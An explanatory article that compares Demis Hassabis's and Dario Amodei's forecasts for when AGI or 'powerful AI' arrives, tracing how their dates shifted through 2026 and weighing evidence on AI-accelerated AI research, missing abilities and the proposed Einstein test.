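# Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on how soon AGI arrives

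## The two forecasts, what each man meant, and how the dates moved

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do the whole range of mental work that people do. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI and when it will arrive. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have publicly differed over the date since early 2025. For most of that year, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, while Amodei expected something comparable in 2026 or 2027. In October 2026, Hassabis cut his estimate to two to three years, which puts the two men's stated estimates within months of each other.

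Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded DeepMind, the lab that became Google DeepMind. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), he became the lab's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Hassabis told staff at the time that he believed AGI was close.

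Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He came to AI from biophysics, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, and was vice president of research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training.

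Both men have a financial interest in the question. In January 2026, at a Davos session transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, and linked that growth to the rising ability of its models. Anthropic is independent and has to keep raising capital, so it benefits if investors believe these trends will continue. Hassabis has Alphabet's backing and depends less on any one funding round, but he also leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, as the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Hassabis knows that commercial interest can influence a forecast, and Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, described him as quick to call out people who hype AI for business ends.

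### AGI and powerful AI

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI means a system "capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can". In his view, it should perform consistently across every kind of mental task and be able to invent. A computer can already play Go at champion level, but Hassabis wants to know whether one could have invented Go, or come up with relativity given only what Einstein had to work from. He has since turned this into what he calls the Einstein Test. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the test as training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. At Davos, Hassabis widened the definition again to include working robotics.

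Amodei's term is "powerful AI". He set out its properties in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated them word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026). He calls the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning very many copies of such a system running at once.

| Property | AGI (Hassabis) | Powerful AI (Amodei) |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The human range, up to the greatest scientists | Above a Nobel laureate |
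| Breadth | Every cognitive task, with consistent performance | Most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing |
| Invention | Must come up with new hypotheses and theories | Must prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels; no explicit demand for new scientific theories |
| Independence | No separate condition, though he names planning and long-term memory as abilities still missing in early 2025 | Carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks alone, and asks for clarification when it needs to |
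| Tools | No condition | Everything a remote worker has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet |
| Physical world | Working robotics (added at Davos) | No body, but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer |
| Scale and speed | No condition | Millions of copies, working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed |

A system that proves major theorems and writes large programs unaided, but cannot run a robot or propose a new physical theory, would not be AGI in Hassabis's sense. His benchmark is the ability to invent such theories, so the system would fail even if he did not require robotics.

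The system as described also falls short of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Its gap in physics need not disqualify it, because he asks for Nobel-level ability in "most" fields. But mathematics and programming are only two of the fields he lists, and although a system can qualify without a body or manual dexterity, it must be able to send working commands to an existing laboratory robot. The system could meet his definition by improving at biology, engineering and writing and by learning to operate existing machines, without ever doing what Einstein did.

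Conversely, a single system that had every human ability, but worked at human speed and cost too much to copy, could meet Hassabis's definition of AGI without being Amodei's "country of geniuses".

Several more terms help explain why the two men expect different dates. Amodei relies on a self-improvement loop, in which AI writes code and does research that produces a better AI, which then does the same work faster. "Closing the loop" means reaching the point where this process runs without a human. (Benjamin Larsen, who introduced the Davos session for the World Economic Forum, used the phrase more loosely, for any AI that acts, observes the result and adapts.) Hassabis points to missing ingredients, abilities that current systems lack and that may each need a research breakthrough. Two that often come up are continual learning, the ability to learn lasting new things from experience after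 training has ended, and a world model, an internal model of how the physical world behaves that a system can use to predict and plan. Hassabis also expects faster automation in verifiable domains, fields such as coding and mathematics where a computer can check an answer quickly, than in sciences where somebody has to run an experiment. He complains that today's systems are very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others, a pattern called jagged intelligence.

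### What they forecast, and when

Two of the statements in the table below need context. In *Big Interview: Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work*, from mid-2025, the interviewer reminded Hassabis that he had founded DeepMind on a 20-year mission and had five years left. Hassabis agreed that the lab was on track, but gave a longer window and a probability. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes his forecast conditional on the scaling laws holding up for a while longer.

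The calendar years come from adding each time span to the month when the speaker gave it. The speakers' statements are paraphrased except where quoted.

| Date | Forecast | Calendar years | Stated confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hassabis** | | | | |
| January 2025 | "a handful of years away", then "three to five years away" | 2028–30 | "probably" | Kantrowitz |
| Spring 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–35 | No probability | Public remarks |
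| Mid-2025 | "in the next five to 10 years" | 2030–35 | "maybe 50% chance" | *Big Interview: Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work* |
| January 2026 | "five to 10 years away" | 2031–36 | No figure of his own; the moderator recalled 50% by the end of the decade | World Economic Forum |
| April 2026 | Within five years | By 2031 | Very likely | 澎湃新闻 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–31, or 2028–32 with the margin | No probability | 澎湃新闻 |
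| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | No probability | Kanchwala, on a *Wall Street Journal* profile |
| **Amodei** | | | | |
| 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest | "could" | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| January 2025 | "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years | 2027–28 | No probability | Kanchwala, third-hand |
| March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | The same | Expects | Anthropic's submission to the White House science office |
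| January 2026, Davos | "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer" | 2027–28, or a little later | "might" | World Economic Forum |
| January 2026, essay | One to two years; the next few years | 2027–28; about 2029 | "decent chance"; "very strong chance" | Amodei |
| February 2026 | One to three years; within ten years | 2027–29; by 2036 | About even; about 90% | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel |
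| June 2026 | If scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer" | 2027–28 | "likely", on that condition | Amodei |

Amodei's statements vary considerably in strength. The 2024 essay gives only an earliest date. The firmest statement is Anthropic's submission of March 2025, in which the company told the government that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. "Expect" ordinarily means more likely than not, but the company gave no probability. By January 2026 Amodei was more guarded. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he denied that powerful AI was "definitely coming in 1–2 years" but said there was a decent chance of it, which one reader might take as 30% and another as 60%. He also asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027, but that was a thought experiment about national security and should not be counted as a forecast. The February interview is more useful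 because he gave probabilities. He put the chance at about 90% within ten years and, on what he called a hunch, at roughly even within one to three.

Amodei's dates also refer to the technology, not its effects. He adds in a footnote that many of the consequences for society may take a few years longer. He can therefore forecast both an AI better than everyone at everything in one to two years and the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years.

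Hassabis has given a probability only once in this record, a 50% chance "in the next five to 10 years", which could mean even odds by 2030, by 2035, or by some year in between. Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, who moderated the Davos session, used the earliest date when she reminded him that he had given a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", and later in the conversation he described his timeline as five to ten years.

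Those two answers are inconsistent. Five to ten years from January 2026 is 2031 to 2036, but a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 puts half the probability before that range begins. Hassabis was most likely repeating a round phrase from 2025, when it meant 2030 to 2035 and the 50% point fell at or near the start of the range. Repeating the phrase a year later pushes the forecast back by a year.

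Amodei did the same thing. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and presented this as what he had already written in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Counted from when each piece was written, the two-year estimate moved from 2026 to 2028. At Davos, Minton Beddoes gave his older date as 2026 or 2027, and Amodei said he did not think it would turn out to be "that far off". The window that Anthropic gave the White House is now open and due to close in early 2027. Amodei's statements from 2026 allow for a delay of roughly one to two years beyond it.

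### The October 2026 revision

Hassabis's forecast appears to have shortened sharply, to two to three years. Kanchwala reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal*, "It's soon," and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The profile compares the new forecast with the three to five years he gave earlier in 2026, but omits the five to ten he gave in January. Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite longer forecasts from Davos and from a February summit in India, and says exactly how his forecast changed is disputed.

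The midpoints of his ranges give a rough measure of how far his forecast has moved. The midpoint was early 2029 in January 2025, the middle of 2033 at Davos in January 2026, the middle of 2030 in June 2026, and the spring of 2029 in October. So during 2026 he brought AGI forward by about four years if the Davos range is taken at face value, and by less than two if his real view that January was an even chance of AGI by 2030. Compared with January 2025, his range is narrower and its midpoint is only a few months later. Two to three years sounds much nearer than three to five mainly because 21 months have passed.

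The reason for the change is less clear. 澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs as one factor. The company has several drug candidates in preclinical studies and plans to start its first human trial by the end of 2026. In a technical report, it said its design platform was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to other molecules. This is good evidence that AI can speed up one branch of science, but weak evidence for AGI as Hassabis defines it, because a specialised drug-design tool can improve enormously without coming any closer to inventing a theory of its own. In April Hassabis had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, and neither report of the October interview mentions a specific missing ingredient that someone has since supplied.

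It is also unclear what the new date covers. Both reports define AGI by human cognitive abilities and leave out the robotics that Hassabis added at Davos. If he was thinking only of cognition in October, the date may have moved earlier partly because the target was easier.

The two forecasts are now only months apart. Amodei's statement of June 2026 runs to the middle of 2028, and Hassabis's range begins late that year. At Davos, Amodei had said one to two years and Hassabis five to ten, which left a gap of three years. Amodei's hunch in February of one to three years reaches early 2029 and so overlaps with Hassabis's range. But Hassabis's definition of AGI still requires a machine that could have discovered relativity, and Amodei's does not. In that respect Hassabis is now making the bolder prediction, since his date is only slightly later.

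## Amodei's reason: AI that builds the next AI

Amodei expects powerful AI soon because of a self-improvement loop, in which AI builds the next AI. He said in the World Economic Forum session at Davos that he had this loop in mind when he made his forecast.

The loop begins with scaling laws, which let a developer count on a larger model being better. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for success. This method suits coding because the results can be checked. The finished model can write much of the software for training its successor and run some of the experiments that show which training methods work best, so the successor arrives sooner. The successor is also better at coding and research, so the model after it should take even less time.

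Some steps do not get faster in this way. Amodei named chips, their manufacture and the time it takes to train a model. How much these steps limit the overall speed-up depends on their share of total development time. In a made-up example, a new model takes 100 days to develop, with 50 days for programming and analysis and 50 for training runs and waiting for hardware. If AI does the programming and analysis ten times as fast, the total falls to 55 days, which makes development about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming and analysis would only double the speed. But if programming and analysis made up 90 of the 100 days, the same tenfold gain would cut the total to 19 days, making development more than five times as fast.

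Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Anthropic has already run into it. In *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of its work AI now does, the company says human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code.

In February 2026, in the podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei guessed that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15 to 20%, against perhaps 5% six months earlier. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the lab with the best coding model had not pulled ahead if better coding models help to build better models. Amodei answered that a 5% gain had been too small to matter and that the advantage was only then starting to grow. That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei,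 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

### Whether the loop needs a breakthrough

Amodei told Patel that he had held the same basic view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever new methods matter little and that progress depends mostly on computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale. He thinks reinforcement learning is now repeating the history of pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, began to generalise. Amodei expects the same to happen as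 developers extend reinforcement learning from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks.

Patel objected that if a system could learn as people do, it would not need expensive practice environments to master Excel or a web browser. Amodei conceded that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words, far more than any person sees. He guessed that this does not matter. On his account, training does some of what evolution did for people, and the trained model can then learn from whatever is in its context, the text it can consider at one time. A context of a million words would take a person days or weeks to read.

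This is why Amodei thinks continual learning may be unnecessary. Patel said he still hires people to pick clips from transcripts because a model does the job at about seven out of ten and he can't help it improve. A human editor, he said, learns his tastes over several months. Amodei replied that broad training and learning within the context "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, though there could be gaps. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. One route is to make the context longer, which he regards as an engineering problem.

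Amodei's best evidence came from coding, where he rarely hears people complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel pointed out that a codebase is a written record of the job, which few other jobs have. This is a good reason not to generalise from coding to video editing, but it is a weaker objection to the self-improvement loop, because AI research also leaves a record of code, logs and results. Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, discovering something like CRISPR or writing a novel. Hassabis shares that doubt and gives it far more weight.

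Patel also asked why Anthropic was not buying more computing power, since it seemed odd to spend less than competitors if a country of geniuses is one to three years away and worth trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order them before it knows what its revenue will be. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, as it had since 2023, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could commit to buying $1 trillion of computing a year. But if Anthropic made that commitment and revenue came to only $800 billion, or the growth arrived a year late, it would go bankrupt.

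That explains how someone can believe the forecast and still spend cautiously, but it fits less well with Amodei's reason for the forecast. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that once AI can build its own successor, the supply of computing power will largely determine the pace of progress. A company that expected to reach that point in a year or two would want extra chips for research as well as for customers. Anthropic's caution is only weak evidence against the forecast, but it does mean the company is unwilling to risk its survival on the forecast being right.

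### Greenblatt's milestones

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out to make Anthropic's forecast testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He first had to decide how firm the forecast was. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in a blog post about its March 2025 submission to the White House, but in the submission itself it wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%.

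He then worked out that powerful AI would have to be able to carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help. It would also have to be able to do nearly all the remote work at any given company or lab in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI was obviously incapable of all of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

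To get earlier tests, he worked backwards from March 2027. He took *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and shortened its timetable to about 60% of the original length. Each speed-up below means that AI helps as much as if every research engineer worked that many times faster, in meetings and design as well as coding.

| Date | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
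|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers are 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |

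Greenblatt expected progress three to four times slower than this. His main evidence was a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need for it. If the trend held, AI would complete 16-hour tasks with a 50% success rate by the end of 2026. He guessed that the tasks would be about half as long for real engineering work inside an AI company. He also doubted that faster engineering would speed up everything else. Making engineers effectively ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, which is close to the invented example above. After AI had automated engineering, powerful AI might take another one to four years, because the last few missing skills are often hard to add.

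Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument that, since AI had gone from barely doing software engineering on its own to doing it fairly well in 18 months, another 18 months might be enough. He also accepted that METR's trend had a short history, which should make him less certain. But he still thought powerful AI probably would not arrive by early 2027, even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026. He forecast that research engineers would be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026 and perhaps twice as fast by early 2027. By early 2027, he also expected AI to succeed more often than not at tasks that take a full working day.

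AI beat that forecast early. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, from April 2026, Greenblatt put the speed-up at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time he wrote. That was below the March milestone but close to what he had expected in December. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, so the model had reached the end-of-year trend by about the middle of the year. Half of 16 hours is a working day, which matches the March milestone. Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. He explained the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering).

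The June and September milestones are harder to check, because the best later evidence is about AI progress as a whole. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Greenblatt's compressed timetable reaches powerful AI six months ahead of the same scenario, so by this measure Anthropic was roughly keeping to the timetable he had thought so unlikely.

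Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that engineers have to be ten times as fast for AI progress to rise by 70%. A speed-up of 1.7 times therefore suggests that Anthropic had passed his September milestone. That inference is shaky because some of the gain may have come from AI doing research as well as engineering. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

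Even so, METR's findings favour Amodei's account of the mechanism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice its fastest earlier rate, with AI plausibly the cause. The company recently said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's report that Anthropic already has.

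None of this makes early 2027 likely. After shortening their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. Greenblatt's version of powerful AI is more capable than that. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Greenblatt is probably right about early 2027, but he underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research.

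### The software-engineer forecast

At Davos, Amodei also guessed that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish, which would mean between July 2026 and January 2027.

People often confuse this with his forecasts about lines of code. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt thought the 90% forecast had failed. Amodei told Patel it had come true at Anthropic and among many users of its models, but he also called it a very weak criterion. A model could write every line of code without doing a software engineer's other work, such as setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing design documents. Even if models did all of today's tasks, he said, engineers would not necessarily be out of work, because they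 could manage the models instead.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The most relevant figure is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May. But another Claude model graded the sessions, and the engineers chose what to ask for.

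Work outside Anthropic gives a less favorable picture. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI-written changes are good enough for a project to accept. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it benefits from progress in this field but also sees where agents fail. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions leave some requirements unstated, as a colleague's might. A model may have to find a second instance of a bug it has fixed, or a tool already in the project that does the job. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero.

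In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These scores are weighted averages of many criteria, so they don't mean a maintainer would accept 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes. The test also doesn't measure how much a model would achieve with an engineer reviewing its work and sending it back for correction, which is how many companies use these systems. But Amodei's forecast was about models doing the job from start to finish, so needing that engineer counts against the forecast. Cognition itself considers software engineering by AI agents "far from solved".

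With the window almost over, the claim that models do "most" of the software engineering is defensible at Anthropic, where people still set the goals and review much of the code. "Most" looks premature for software engineering in general, and "all" looks wrong in both cases.

### Choosing what to try next

To build the next AI without human help, AI also has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this separately from coding. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The test had eight unpublished tasks in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, each with a limit of 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions,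 and kept the best human result.

They then compared how much computing time the models and the experts needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model cost an average of $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for a human. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Greater efficiency eases one of the limits Amodei named at Davos, because a lab that chooses its experiments twice as well needs half the chip time to learn the same thing. But the quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

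The tasks were also easier to score than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. That drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts weren't given the harder version. The models had a more basic weakness in judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between repeated runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

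Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the 540 AI submissions they classified, but every component already existed in the research literature. The same was true of the human submissions, so the result may reflect the tasks more than the models.

TasteVal cannot show whether AI can choose a worthwhile problem, because the problem comes with the task. Other tests suggest that models are weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human researchers,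 although this method counts a good idea as a failure if nobody pursued it.

Anthropic ran its own test on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had already chosen well, models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time. The models seem more useful for catching a researcher's mistakes than for replacing a good researcher's judgment.

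Anthropic answers that the loop can make a lot of progress without that judgment. Big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and in between most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still choose the problems. Their choices would then be another slow step of the kind Amdahl's law describes, and would limit how fast the loop could run.

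## Hassabis's reason: missing abilities and slow experiments

Hassabis agrees that AI can speed up AI development, at least in coding and mathematics, but he has had two reasons for expecting AGI later than Amodei does. He thinks today's systems lack certain abilities, and that adding them may take one or two research breakthroughs. He also thinks progress is slower where nobody can check an answer quickly, as in chemistry and robotics. Either could be true without the other. Continual learning might need a new idea even if a computer could test that idea overnight, and a drug trial would take years even if a perfect AI scientist had designed the drug.

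### The missing abilities

Hassabis gave Kantrowitz a list of missing abilities in January 2025 and a longer one a year later, in Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. He repeated much of the longer list at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, in IISc's *Fireside Chat*.

| Ability | January 2025 | January and February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
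| Reasoning | Missing | Only long-term reasoning still missing |
| Planning | Hierarchical planning missing | Long-term planning missing |
| Memory | Long-term memory missing | Needs to be better and more selective |
| Continual learning | Not mentioned | Missing |
| World model | Not mentioned | Essential for long-term planning; early versions exist |
| Consistency | Missing | Missing |
| New questions and theories | Missing | Missing |

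He offered these as examples, so the two additions may not mean he changed his mind. The clearest change is that he no longer listed reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps, as a general weakness.

Hierarchical planning means dividing a distant goal into smaller goals, and those into steps. Hassabis's example of a long-term plan is spending four years on a degree to have a better job in ten. He thinks AI needs a world model to plan this way, because comparing plans requires predicting where each would lead. Google's video generator, Veo, has the beginnings of one, since it can produce 10 or 20 seconds of video in which liquids and objects move realistically. Genie 3 turns a written description into a world that a user can explore, but that world stays coherent for only a minute.

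Hassabis complains that AI systems store too much and learn too little from it. At a summit in Delhi covered by Mathrubhumi (2026), he said that developers train a model and then release it "kind of frozen". Anything the model picks up later stays in its context and does not change the model. Hassabis, who wrote his doctoral thesis on memory and imagination, compares the context to human working memory. People can hold about seven items at once, while Gemini can hold a million tokens, the small units into which a model divides text or video. But a million tokens cover only about 20 minutes of video, and searching through them all takes a lot of computation. At that rate, a person's 16 waking hours would take 48 million tokens. Hassabis would rather have a system that selects what is worth keeping, compresses it and discards the rest.

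Amodei, by contrast, thinks a longer context may make continual learning unnecessary. The two men have different kinds of work in mind. A million words of text may be enough to learn a programming job, but a robot would fill a context of similar size in 20 minutes just by looking around. Amodei's approach therefore looks more promising for office work than for the physical world. Hassabis still disagreed with it in June 2026, when 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) quoted him as saying that long contexts do not remove the need for memory and consolidation.

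Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean that a system should not win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then fail a fairly simple problem because of its wording. He considers coming up with new questions and theories harder still. Solving any number of Erdős problems, the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, would not satisfy him, because someone else had already thought of the questions. At IISc he said scientific taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking, was probably the hardest thing for machines to copy. He expects them to need to run their own experiments to acquire it, as doctoral students do.

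### What counts as a breakthrough

In December 2025, Hassabis told Mike Allen of Axios that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs besides scaling. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) quotes him as wanting "a Transformer level or AlphaGo level type of breakthrough". Some summaries, including TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, mention only the transformer.

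The omission matters because the two achievements were different kinds of advance. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, was a new design for neural networks and now underlies nearly all language models. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks, reinforcement learning and a search method, all of which already existed. If AlphaGo is the standard, a clever combination of known techniques could count as a breakthrough. Hassabis excludes the routine innovation that goes into scaling, but the boundary is vague. If a lab solved continual learning by combining three existing methods, Hassabis could call it a breakthrough while Amodei could call it engineering.

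A forecast that depends on breakthroughs also depends on how many are needed. Suppose, for illustration, that they arrive at random, once every three years on average. The chance of getting at least one within two and a half years is about 57%, but the chance of getting at least two is only 20%. Over seven and a half years, the chances are 92% and 71%. The vagueness of "one or two" therefore matters much more now that Hassabis forecasts two to three years than it did when he forecast five to ten.

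### Answers that take weeks to check

Hassabis expects faster automation in the verifiable domains, where feedback comes quickly. A computer can test a program in seconds or minutes, and proof-checking software can confirm a formal proof in hours at most. To find out whether a new compound works, a chemist has to make and test it, which can take weeks or much longer.

How long an experiment takes affects how fast an AI system can learn by trial and error. If each test takes a minute, the system can make 1,440 attempts in a day, each informed by the last, but if each test takes three weeks, it can make only 17 in a year. A laboratory can test thousands of compounds side by side, but it still has to wait for the results before using them to choose the next batch.

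Robots have a similar problem, which is why Hassabis said that "hardware in the loop" may limit how fast AI can improve itself. A robot that needs five minutes to load a dishwasher can practise at most 288 times a day, and the practice wears it out. Developers can buy more robots or train them in simulation. But a simulation is only useful if it behaves like the real world, which requires a good world model.

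Hassabis's best-known work, AlphaFold, shows that AI can sometimes replace slow experiments. In a conversation at Stanford, he said that finding the structure of a single protein used to take years and that AlphaFold does it in seconds (McDowell, 2026). But AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over 50 years, and few other problems come with so many past results. Finding a protein's structure is also only a small part of drug discovery, which takes ten years on average. Isomorphic Labs is trying to predict other properties, such as whether a compound is toxic and how the body absorbs it.

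Slow experiments are a better reason to expect slow progress on cures than on AGI. An AI company can test an idea for a better model by training one, without waiting for a chemistry laboratory. Hassabis granted at Davos that the self-improvement loop could work in coding and mathematics. The delay applies to AGI mainly because his definition includes robotics and original natural science.

Hassabis also doubts that models can reach AGI by improving themselves through text and code alone. AI科技大本营's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”* (June 2026) reported this view and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example of such a model. He thinks an intelligent system has to understand the physical world, which is one reason Google DeepMind puts so much work into video models.

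### The Einstein test

At IISc, Hassabis described an Einstein test in which a system with a 1911 knowledge cut-off has to come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. (The transcript dates the theory to 1950, evidently a mistake for 1915.) Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes another version, from May 2026, in which the system knows only the physics from before 1905 and has to derive special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time.

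The cut-off year affects how hard the test is. In 1907 Einstein published the insight that led him to general relativity, that someone in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A system with a 1911 cut-off would start with that clue.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, offers a reason why current models would fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering deduction, or working out what follows from given assumptions, but has no mechanism for proposing new explanations. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data that it is hard to describe the discovery as finding a pattern.

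Michael Hla has tried something like the test on a small scale. According to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Mentat reports that it produced flashes of modern physics but no genuine derivation. This is weak evidence for Hassabis's view, because leading models are far larger and are trained on trillions of words. Hla's model may have failed because it was trained on too little text, and too little text from the period may survive to train a much better one.

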